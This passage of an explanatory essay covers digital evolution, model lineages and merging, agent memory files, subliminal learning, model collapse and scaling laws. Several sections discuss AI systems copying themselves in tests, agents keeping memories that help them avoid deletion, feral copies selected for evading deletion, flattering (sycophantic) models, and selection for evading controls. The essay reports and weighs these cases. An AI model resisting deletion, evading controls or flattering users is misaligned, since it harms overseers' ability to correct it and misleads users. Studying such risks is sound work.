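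Kumar and colleagues provide some support for the first part of this. A warrior that the language model wrote in one attempt beat fewer than 2% of human-written warriors on average, while the warriors evolved from its proposals could together beat 89%. Selection had clearly produced better warriors than the model could write unaided. But the champions still changed less and less, so better proposals alone didn't keep evolution going. The team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and early trials with larger models brought no significant improvement. Inventing new tasks might help more. To show this, someone would have to run such a system for a long time and measure whether its tasks were new or variations on what people had already written about.

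### Whether life's possibilities can be listed

Stuart Kauffman, whose switching networks suggested that order could arise without selection, thinks the problem is deeper than missing ingredients. One of his arguments, as Solé and colleagues explain it, is that there are 20¹⁰⁰⁰ possible proteins 1,000 units long, a number with more than 1,300 digits. The universe will never make more than a tiny fraction of them, so which ones exist depends on history.

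There are about 10⁷⁷ possible 32-byte programs and about 10¹²⁰ possible Tierra programs of 80 instructions, too many for any computer to try. Having more possibilities than can ever be tried therefore can't distinguish life from programs.

Kauffman has developed a better argument, about uses, with the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologist Johannes Jaeger. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or spear a fish. Nobody can complete this list, because the uses depend on what else is around, including things that don't exist yet. Organisms also find new uses for their parts. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly. Selection acts on what a part does in its circumstances, so nobody can list in advance every feature it will act on. A program's language, by contrast, fixes every possible state and operation from the start. The three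 conclude that a program can only search a space that someone has already defined, while the biosphere keeps creating new possibilities.

The experiments count against part of this argument, because it compares a program's states with an organism's uses, which are different things. Ray could in principle have listed every possible state of Tierra's memory, but he had no list of uses. The ancestor's copying routine acquired a new use when parasites started to run it, and another when hyper-parasites used it to capture the parasites' processors. The Z80 register that delivered *n* became a way to distinguish a test from an interaction. If the physics is correct and atoms also have a fixed set of possible states, the biosphere is in the same position as the program, and any difference between them would have to be in the supply of new uses.

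Digital runs do stall, as Kauffman, Roli and Jaeger predict, so the evidence here is more favourable to them. All the new uses in Tierra served copying, and they became rarer or less interesting as the runs went on, whereas living things have kept producing new uses for billions of years.

However, small worlds and short lists of tasks could also make a system stall. One way to separate the explanations is to enlarge a stalled system and see whether it starts again. The Z80 researchers did something like this when they doubled the number of niches to 64 and added harder polynomials. Programs still only 32 bytes long evolved to evaluate polynomials up to the sixth degree, so their earlier limit had come at least partly from the tasks and not from the language. Kauffman, Roli and Jaeger could fairly reply that people had supplied the new tasks, and that a biosphere doesn't need anyone to do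 this.

Their argument is strongest against a program that is closed off from everything else, as Tierra was. It is harder to apply to AlphaEvolve, because its language model learned from text that people wrote about the world, its users bring it new problems, and some of its programs schedule real computers. What such a system can produce depends partly on things outside it, and nobody has a complete list of those things.

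## Inheritance and selection among AI systems in use

AlphaEvolve's programs compete inside a search that one company runs. Elsewhere, people copy, alter and discard AI systems in very large numbers, and nobody controls the whole process. A newer system can inherit an older model's weights, a mixture of several models' weights, an agent's instruction files, or text written by an earlier model. Whether natural selection is at work depends on how faithfully copying preserves the differences between variants and on why some variants spread.

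### Family trees of models

A computer can copy a model's weights exactly. Variation comes mostly from fine-tuning, in which a developer starts with a parent model's weights and trains them further for a particular purpose.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced lineages among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection. One tree starts with an IBM Granite 3.1 language model. Its 18 children were five fine-tunes and 13 quantisations, which are copies that store each weight less precisely to save memory. Only two, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, but the tree grew to 147 models over five generations.

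The team compared the models' metadata rather than their weights. A model's metadata is a short record of details such as its licence, languages and task. The team counted the words in each record, gave rare words more importance, and scored each pair of records from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). The general pattern was the same with two other similarity measures, and also when the team compared model cards, the longer documents in which developers describe their models.

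Models in the same family resembled one another much more than random pairs did, so there is some heredity. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which blind mutation wouldn't produce. Suppose a record has 100 entries and each child changes ten of them at random. A child then shares 90 entries with its parent, but two siblings share only about 81. If every child makes the same ten changes, siblings share all 100. The real models were somewhere in between, and their changes had clear directions:

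- **Licences** changed in 15% of cases, usually from restrictive to permissive. Google's Gemma licence requires developers to pass its terms on with any derived model, yet its most frequent replacements were two licences without those terms.
- **Languages** became fewer, and the remaining one was usually English.
- **Documentation** shrank. A child's model card was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".
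- **Tasks** changed in 23% of cases, broadly from extracting features, through translating and generating text, to classification and reinforcement learning.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that models are evolving under pressure from the market and from developers' habits. But in the Price equation, a consistent difference between parents and children belongs to the transmission term, not the selection term. If 100 models with a restrictive licence have one child each, and 15 of the children switch to a permissive licence, permissive licences spread even though every model had the same number of children. Evidence of selection would have to show that a trait causes the models carrying it to have more children.

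Some models leave more descendants than others. The image generator FLUX.1-dev had the most children, while the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, so which model is "fittest" depends on the measure. The study is good evidence of heredity and directed variation, at least in how developers describe their models. However, a developer can change a licence label without changing the model's weights, and the trees include only the relationships that developers recorded.

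### Merged models

A merge combines the weights of two or more models. Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction, and they found that merges are much rarer than the other ways of deriving a model.

The simplest way to merge models is to average their weights. This usually works only if the parents descend from the same base model, because networks trained separately tend to store their abilities in different places. Averaging also dilutes what each parent learned. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the base model, and fine-tuning raised it to 1.4 in one parent but left it at 1.0 in the other. The merged model's weight is 1.2, and merging that model with another whose weight is still 1.0 gives 1.1.

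The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised this problem against Darwin in 1867. Many people then thought inheritance blended the parents' traits, which meant a useful new trait would fade before it could spread. Genes avoid the problem because parents pass them on whole. Some merging methods avoid it by adding each parent's changes in full, which would keep the weight at 1.4, but changes from different parents can then interfere with each other.

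People decide which merged models to keep, mostly by testing them. In 2024 Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI automated part of this by using CMA-ES to search for good proportions for mixing a Japanese language model with models trained for mathematics. The best merged model solved Japanese maths problems better than any of its parents. Variation, heredity and selection were all present, but the researchers chose the parents and the test.

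### Files that agents pass on

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a browser. Two agents can use the same weights and still behave differently, because their text files differ. These files include prompts (standing instructions), skills (instructions for a kind of task) and memories of earlier work. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) count prompts, memories, tools and code among the things that can persist as an agent's inheritance.

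Computers copy these files exactly, but a file's effect depends on the model that reads it. A skill that works well with one model may work badly with that model's replacement.

*Mara Chain* (2026) describes a system that keeps an agent's prompts, scripts and settings in an ordinary folder. When the agent fails, another part of the system analyses the failure and writes an altered version of the folder. The system tests the new version, and a selection procedure decides which versions to eliminate. In *FreeEvolve* (2026), the agent runs the search itself. Claude Code, an Anthropic coding agent, receives a file of instructions on how to evolve programs, then decides which candidate to edit, what to run and when to stop. People still designed the agent's basic cycle of reading, acting and observing.

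Unlike genes, memories record what an agent learned during its own work. The agent can write a lesson into a file that its successors start with, which von Neumann's machine could not do. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls the inheritance of learned improvements Lamarckian and distinguishes it from Darwinian selection among existing variants. It also uses the term "agent-directed evolution" for cases where the agent controls how much effort goes into searching.

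What spreads among AI systems depends on the selection pressures they face. Rana and Singh list benchmark scores, user engagement, market performance and evasion of controls among the possible pressures. A memory that helps an agent finish its tasks and one that helps it avoid deletion could both persist, with very different consequences.

### Text that trains later models

Developers also train new models on text that older models generated, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because they collected it from the Internet. This should be a poor form of heredity, since the text is only a sample of what the older model can do.

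In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that generated text can pass on traits it doesn't mention, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. The researchers told a teacher model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those sequences. The student sometimes acquired the obsession, and might answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

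Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally passed on only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. They also proved that if the two start with the same weights, a small enough step of gradient descent on the teacher's output can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the output is about. The numbers affect weights that are already nearly the same as the teacher's, rather than carrying a coded message that any model could learn from.

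The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If so, this form of inheritance may matter little outside that technique. But the effect was reliable in several OpenAI models, where the explanation is hard to test because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service. Cloud and colleagues also reported a similar effect in a small image-recognition network without LoRA. It therefore seems too early to dismiss subliminal learning in general.

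Traits can also be lost when one model learns from another's output. If a word makes up one in 1,000 words of a model's output, a random sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of missing it. The next model can't recover the word if it trains only on that sample. Rare genes disappear from small populations by drift in the same way.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes a series of language models, each trained on the previous one's output. The models got worse over successive generations, a decline researchers call model collapse. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Keeping a tenth of the original text in each round made the decline much smaller.

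Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), observed that developers don't usually throw old data away. In a simple statistical model, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations when each new dataset replaced the last, but never exceeded about 1.64 times its starting value when the datasets accumulated. However, Dohmatob and colleagues, in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), found conditions in which even 1% of generated data kept a model from improving as its training set grew.

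These results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers use "collapse" for different things, from a total breakdown to slower improvement. A breakdown looks avoidable if developers keep human-written text in the training data and remove bad output. For example, a developer can keep only the generated proofs that a checking program accepts. This selection counteracts drift, as selection can in a living population.

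### AI systems that help build their successors

Butler's machines relied on people to reproduce them, but AI systems now do part of that work themselves. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Both figures come from the company, which used its own models to rate who was leading. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

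OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct it and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. In an independent test by Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), agents did all the engineering on research questions from unpublished papers, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

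The share of code an AI writes also doesn't measure its share of the thinking, since a person who decides what to build and then accepts 1,000 lines from Claude may have contributed more than the line count suggests.

People still supply the chips, data centres and electricity, choose the goals, and decide which models to release. The work AI systems do is also closer to engineering than to reproduction. When Claude writes training code for a new model, it doesn't pass on its weights. Its traits are more likely to reach that model through text it writes or scores for training.

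### The argument that competition selects for selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this kind of development will go badly for people unless they intervene. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Competition between companies and between countries will make selection strong. Those who hold back a useful but risky system will lose ground to those who don't.
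3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
4. The AI systems that spread will therefore tend to be selfish, and as they take over more work, people will lose control.

The first step is well supported if Lewontin's conditions are enough. The second step depends on how much rivals can agree on, since common rules could remove the advantage of taking risks.

The third step depends on an unusual meaning of "selfish". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense. One of its examples is a system that helps people build more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to understand. Such a system counts as selfish because its success weakens human control, even if it doesn't want anything.

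With this definition, the argument doesn't depend on AI systems developing a survival instinct. A company might replace its managers with obedient software because it is cheaper, and competitors might have to do the same. Influence would move from people to machines even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked. But the case for the third step comes mostly from biology, where selfishness means favouring one's own survival and offspring. Evidence about animals doesn't establish that software chosen for its low cost will behave the same way.

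### Domestication as the better comparison

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI development resembles the domestication of animals. They accept that it meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, but argue that companies, customers and regulators choose which systems to keep, and mostly want helpful, obedient ones. Dogs, unlike wolves, similarly left more descendants if people liked them.

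*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive or sycophantic rather than domineering. Sycophancy supports the comparison between AI selection and domestication, but it is also a concern, because a model that flatters its users has adapted to what people reward, which isn't always what they would want on reflection.

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw almost the same distinction. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises in an open environment, as it did among Tierra's parasites. They think AI is moving towards the second kind, and give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the machine's agents still reproduce largely according to their scores on coding tests that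 people chose. He is right about that system, because its agents never had to survive outside the experiment.

Their dispute is harder to settle where nobody has central control. Once a company publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, advertisers and criminals can all make their own versions. Müller and colleagues regard this as closer to ecology than to breeding. Boudry points out that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred crops and dogs without a central plan, and that their different tastes produced many breeds. A criminal who breeds an AI system for attacks is still selecting traits on purpose, which is a good reason not to call the process blind.

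The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, gives a stronger objection in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, its account of the April paper. Farmers select for traits such as milk or wool, which don't help an animal escape, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI do so. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it has no opportunity to resist control. An agent that can write code and use the Internet would be a much better test.

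Breeders also need to tell good variants from bad ones, because they can't select against a fault that nobody has seen. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that developers can test a complex system only by its behaviour, which makes rare failures easy to miss. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, yet the model will fail about 100 times in its first ten million conversations with the public.

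All of these researchers agree that feral AI systems, which copy themselves without human control, would be dangerous. Attempts to delete them could select for copies that are harder to delete, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one copy in 1,000 has a variation that helps it hide, and each clean-up removes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of those with the variation. If the survivors multiply again between clean-ups, copies with the variation make up about 1% of the population after the first clean-up, 9% after the second and half after the third.

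Some AI systems have copied themselves in tests. Müller and colleagues consider this a step towards uncontrolled evolution, although they accept that the ability did not evolve. Boudry thinks feral AI will probably appear one day, by accident or through malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping the defenders. Müller and colleagues reply that the worst possible outcome is bad enough to justify acting before anyone can be sure.

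The domestication argument therefore holds as long as people control copying, can recognise harmful variants and are willing to discard them. Hendrycks's argument does not require AI systems to become fully feral, because competition might make people unwilling to discard a harmful variant that is profitable. The breeders would still control each system without controlling the direction in which competition was taking them all.

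Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete, centralised control over how AI systems reproduce. Rana and Singh propose narrower measures, such as recording every agent's ancestry and banning agents from obtaining cloud computing by themselves. Such records would also show which variants leave the most descendants, which the Hugging Face study couldn't establish by comparing parents and children.

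### Whether AI could begin a new kind of individual

Biologists call it a major transition when units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. This is how single cells became animals and genes became chromosomes. Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could be another major change in what evolves, a possible "Life 2.0". In their scenario, new lineages of AI systems could come to dominate or replace people.

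Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, consider whether people and AI systems could become so dependent on each other that they evolve as one unit. The idea goes back to Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). Children already inherit their parents' genes. If each child also received an AI device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices, the combination of person and device would have heredity too. Families with a more successful combination could then leave more descendants.

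Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, separates three routes:

- AI systems that don't reproduce could still change which people have children, much as a new environment would. Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit this description, since developers retrain and update them. People would remain the only part that reproduces.
- AI systems could form their own evolving lineages and enter partnerships with people, as two microbes once did to form the complex cell.
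- Parents could pass AI systems on to their children as a regular part of growing up.

The family device still lacks much of what inheritance and selection require. Millions of people use the same few models, so the AI part hardly differs between families and gives selection little to act on. Developers also replace models every few months, while a human generation takes about 25 years, so a child would inherit very little of the parents' AI except perhaps stored memories and preferences.

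Rainey's example of businesses seems more realistic. Firms vary and compete, but they don't usually reproduce. If a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were all in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new site, hire new people and get a similar firm. Franchises already do something like this with training manuals. AI could copy firms more faithfully and much faster, and firms might then keep the employees who fit best with the system.

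The partner that starts a transition doesn't necessarily end up in control. In the complex cell, one of the original microbes gave rise to the nucleus, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up like the mitochondrion even though they made the AI. He presents this as speculation, and it doesn't follow from evolutionary theory. Current systems don't meet his requirement that the combinations of people and AI themselves vary, reproduce and pass on their differences.

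A combination that met the requirement might still not have a mind of its own, because an evolutionary individual need not be a cognitive one (Shi 2026, *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*). A firm that reproduced through its software could evolve as a unit while its employees and AI systems continued to think separately.

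## Why known rules can still give unpredictable behaviour

Developers have every weight of their own models, but Müller and colleagues argue that developers can test a complex system only by its behaviour. Some very small programs, with no learning in them, show how someone can know all the rules a system follows and still not know what it will do.

The Game of Life, a cellular automaton devised by the British mathematician John Conway, can behave unpredictably even though its rules are known. Each cell on a square grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. A pattern of five living cells called the R pentomino grows irregularly and throws off gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Nobody has found a way to tell from the rules alone whether it will grow forever,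 but running it shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

### Weak and strong emergence

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) uses the R pentomino to illustrate its definition of weak emergence. A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules of the parts and the external conditions but can be derived from them only by simulation. The external conditions are the starting state, anything that later enters from outside, and any chance events. The definition depends on which derivations exist rather than on what people know, so even a being that could calculate at any speed would have to go through the steps.

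In strong emergence, the whole has a power over its parts that doesn't come from the parts and their interactions. Bedau calls this "uncomfortably like magic". He also found little science that used the idea, noting that its recent defenders kept citing the same papers, most of them about 25 years old, by two scientists.

The argument about machines doesn't require the strong kind. Barricelli's parasites were unplanned, but anyone who starts with the same numbers and follows the same rules will get the same parasites.

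The weak kind has its own difficulties. Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that there isn't a quicker way to derive the R pentomino's fate, and he relies on the experience of people who have tried to find one. Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that Bedau's definition is also too broad. She would require the large-scale states to be compressible, meaning that they can be described much more briefly than by listing all the parts. A glider is compressible because it can be described as five cells that move one place diagonally every four steps. A patternless jumble would fail this test, even if only a simulation could produce that exact jumble.

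### A shortcut for Rule 90 but not for Rule 30

Two even simpler automata show what a quicker derivation looks like. Each has a single row of cells with the value 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, which the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Two of them are:

- Rule 90: new value = left XOR right
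- Rule 30: new value = left XOR (cell OR right)

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and OR gives 1 if at least one is. Starting from a single 1, with 0s everywhere else, the first rows are:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 draws the pattern of odd and even numbers in Pascal's triangle, where each number is the sum of the two above it. XOR gives 1 when the sum of its inputs is odd, so the automaton shows a 1 for each odd number and a 0 for each even one, with an extra 0 between neighbours. Row 3 of the triangle is 1, 3, 3, 1, so all four numbers become 1s. Row 4 is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, so only the ends do.

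A nineteenth-century theorem by Édouard Lucas can be used to find which entries are odd. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) uses it for related rules. The row number and the entry number, both counted from 0, are each written as a sum of different powers of two. The entry is odd exactly when every power in its sum also appears in the row's. For row 1,000 the sum is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8. Entry 40 is 32 + 8, so it is odd and the cell is 1. Entry 41 is 32 + 8 + 1, and the row's sum has no 1, so the cell is 0. Neither result requires working out the 999 rows in between. If the starting row contains several 1s, each produces its own triangle, and XOR combines them.

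This method does not work for Rule 30 because the rule contains an OR. When one input to an OR is 1, the other makes no difference, so separate triangles no longer combine. The column below the starting cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and looks random from then on. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for answers to three questions about this column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether 0s and 1s are equally common in the long run, and whether finding its *n*th value always takes at least roughly *n* steps. The column does not repeat in the first billion steps, but nobody has proved that it never will.

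A theorem by Erica Jen implies that at most one column of Rule 30 can ever become repetitive, and the later *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out a column that settles on a single value. Some parts of the pattern have shortcuts. Diagonals parallel to the right-hand edge repeat, and Nersissian gives a short formula for the eighth, which has a period of 32 steps. But the centre column crosses a new diagonal at every step, the periods grow without limit, and someone has to work out the formula for each diagonal first.

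Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less work than running it. Based on experiments, he proposed that most automata with complicated behaviour are irreducible, and that this explains why complex systems are so hard to model. If he is right about Rule 30, finding the billionth value in its centre column will always take about as much work as running the rule for a billion steps.

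But failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists. In the early 2000s, Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of only one of the 256 rules, Rule 110, that anyone had proved irreducible (*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*). *Prediction* (2010) reports a proof that a system picked at random from all possible systems is irreducible with probability 1. That doesn't show whether any particular system is irreducible, and people don't pick the systems they study or build at random.

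Irreducibility also doesn't prevent prediction by simulation. A developer can run a copy of a program on a faster computer and see what it will do before the original does it. Bedau notes that some philosophers wouldn't call this a prediction, but it can still serve as a warning.

### Sensitivity, chance and undecidability

A simulation needs the right starting state, and in many systems a small error in that state grows quickly. If the error doubles at every step, an error of one part in a billion becomes as large as the quantity itself in 30 steps. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds only ten steps. This sensitivity to starting conditions is separate from irreducibility. Rule 90 has a shortcut, yet changing one starting cell changes cells 1,000 places away in row 1,000. Rule 30's centre column is hard to predict even when we know the starting row exactly.

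Chance events cause a different problem, because even someone who knows the present state perfectly can't predict the next event. Totals over many events are often still predictable. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but in 1,000 tosses the number of heads will be between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time. Many computer experiments contain no real chance, because a formula generates their "random" mutations from a starting number called the seed. A researcher who records the seed can repeat the run exactly.

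A question is undecidable if no single method can answer it correctly in every case. Turing proved in 1936 that whether a program will ever stop is undecidable. If a checker could always answer this correctly, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist. Conway showed that patterns in Life can carry out any computation, so no method can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. Running a particular pattern can still give the answer, as it did for the R pentomino, which settled.

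In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result. No general method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of what programs compute (which outputs they give for which inputs), if some programs have that property and others lack it. Printing the number 7 is an example. Any program can be changed to hide its usual output and print 7 at the end. The changed program prints 7 only if the original stops, so a perfect test for printing 7 would also be a perfect test for stopping, which Turing had ruled out.

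Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, it takes one line to prove that a program that doubles any whole number always gives an even result. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires, assuming the hardware works correctly. Programmers can also write software in a style that makes such proofs easier, and a checking tool can avoid wrong results by sometimes returning "don't know".

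The same is true of equations. Quanta Magazine's *New Proofs Probe the Limits of Mathematical Truth* (2025) describes a 1970 proof that no method can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a whole-number solution, although a method may work for most of them. Some are easy to decide. For example, *x*² + *y*² = 3 has no whole-number solution, because the only squares small enough are 0 and 1, and two of these add up to at most 2.

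These theorems strictly apply only to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so, like Ashby's machines, it must eventually stop or repeat itself if nothing outside disturbs it. In practice, this helps very little with prediction, because even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ possible states.

### Whether people can understand an intelligent machine

George Dyson predicted in 1997 that an unplanned intelligence would arise in computer networks. In *The Third Law*, Dyson (2019) restates a dictum from his book *Turing's Cathedral* that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand. He sees this as no reason to think intelligent machines are far off, because people can build things they don't understand. He concludes that provably "good" AI is a myth, and that our relationship with true AI will always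 depend on faith.

The dictum describes today's large neural networks rather well, but Dyson gives no argument that it must hold for every system. If understanding a system means being able to predict it, even Rule 30, which fits on one line, is too complicated to understand. If it means knowing how and why the system works, a simple program could in principle behave very intelligently. A short chess program could follow every possible line of play to the end and choose the best move. Its author would understand completely why it never loses from a position it could draw, without knowing its next move. No computer could finish that search in a reasonable time, so practical chess programs use shortcuts that are harder to understand. The dictum may therefore be a fair generalisation about machines with limited computing power, rather than a law.

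Dyson's conclusion about proof doesn't follow even if the dictum is true, because people can sometimes check a result without understanding it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that in November 2026 five physicists accepted an OpenAI model's proof of part of a famous problem about the equations of particle physics. The proof came with about a million lines of code that let a computer confirm its logic, and the physicists checked that this code matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language.

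Proving that an AI system is good would be much harder than solving the physics problem, because mathematicians had stated that problem exactly and nobody has an agreed, exact definition of "good". But this difficulty comes from defining the goal, and it would remain even if the system were simple. Rice's theorem doesn't support Dyson's conclusion either, because it rules out a method that works for all systems, and a developer needs a proof about only one.

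### Prediction at a coarser level

People also make reliable predictions about systems whose details they can't follow. *Prediction* gives the example of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office, whose individual paths become unpredictable after a few collisions. An engineer can still predict the air's pressure from its temperature and density.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for something similar in Wolfram's 256 rules, but they required the coarse prediction to be exact. Their method works as follows:

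1. Divide the row into blocks of *N* cells.
2. Choose a way of labelling each block that throws some information away.
3. Run the automaton for *N* steps from every possible set of three neighbouring blocks.
4. Check that the three old labels always determine the middle block's new label. If they do, the labels follow a rule of their own, and nobody needs the original cells to predict them.

Under Rule 146, for example, a cell becomes 1 when it and its neighbours read 001, 100 or 111, and the resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and labelled a block 1 only if all three cells were 1. These labels, read every three steps, follow Rule 128, in which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. Any solid stretch of 1s therefore shrinks by one block at each end per step of Rule 128. A stretch of nine blocks disappears after five of these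 steps, or 15 steps of Rule 146, whatever the surrounding cells do.

They found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. Another of these, Rule 184, describes simple traffic, in which each 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Labelling each pair of cells by the number of cars in it gives a three-valued automaton that tracks traffic jams without tracking individual cars.

The evidence is weaker for systems known to be irreducible. Nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is, but its simplest coarse version only records that the sequence 01010 never appears after the start, which Israeli and Goldenfeld call trivial. They got a better result with a 14-valued automaton that can carry out any computation. After they filled in the parts of its rule that its designers had left open, a four-valued coarse version correctly tracked several kinds of lasting structure.

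Rule 30 was among the 16 rules for which they found no coarse version, and they don't know whether a larger search would succeed. Even so, some statistical predictions about it are easy. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states that if a coin toss decides each cell of the starting row, the centre cell has an even chance of being 1 at every later step. This is because changing a cell's left neighbour always changes the cell's next value. The result doesn't predict any value in the centre column that grows from a single 1, because that column involves no chance.

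Bedau also suggests finding statistical laws by experiment. Someone could run Life from many random starting patterns and count how many produce a glider within 100 steps. The count would give a reliable probability for the next random pattern, but not for a pattern designed to be unusual.

A coarse prediction is useful only if it keeps the detail that matters. The one for Rule 146 leaves out everything narrower than three cells, so it would not help someone who needs to know the state of a single cell.

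### Systems that evolved and systems that didn't

Evolving populations can also be unpredictable in detail but predictable on a larger scale. Bedau describes a model by Norman Packard in which simulated agents search a grid for food. Their genes control how they respond to their surroundings, and in a later version each agent also has a gene for its own mutation rate. The agents eat the food and get in one another's way, so which strategies work keeps changing. Bedau says only a simulation can reveal how such a population will evolve.

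He and his colleagues nevertheless predicted where the mutation rates would end up. Too much mutation destroys good strategies, and too little prevents new ones from appearing. Earlier runs suggested that the best rate was between about one in 1,000 and one in 100, and selection did drive the rates down into that range. When mutation rates had no effect on survival, they wandered. In one run, the researchers scrambled every agent's behavioural genes at step 333,333, so the population had no good strategies to preserve and needed new ones. The average mutation rate rose sharply, then fell again as the agents recovered.

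Evolution can therefore produce a system whose details nobody can work out in advance, but so can other processes. Conway designed the rules of Life by hand, and Rule 30 is one entry in a complete list of 256, so neither came from selection in a population. Some evolved programs are also easy to predict. For example, a programmer can follow everything that a four-byte copier from the Z80 soup does. Surprising behaviour in a neural network isn't evidence that natural selection produced the network, and the differences between gradient descent and natural selection don't make the network any easier to predict.

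## How far the behaviour of AI systems can be predicted

People who train large language models can also make good coarse predictions. Before training starts, they can forecast a model's average error on ordinary text quite accurately. They have more trouble forecasting whether it will manage a particular task, and even specialists have sometimes been surprised by how models behave in specific situations.

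### Average error and scaling laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of *e*⁻², or about 14%.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls smoothly as models, training data and computing grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to several hundred models:

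loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28.

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain no matter how large both became, because nobody can predict every next word.

| Weights | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.18 | 11% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14% |
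| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 16% |

Each row takes about 100 times as much computation as the one above it, and the improvement from one row to the next roughly halves. A later re-analysis of the same data changed the constants but kept the form of the equation.

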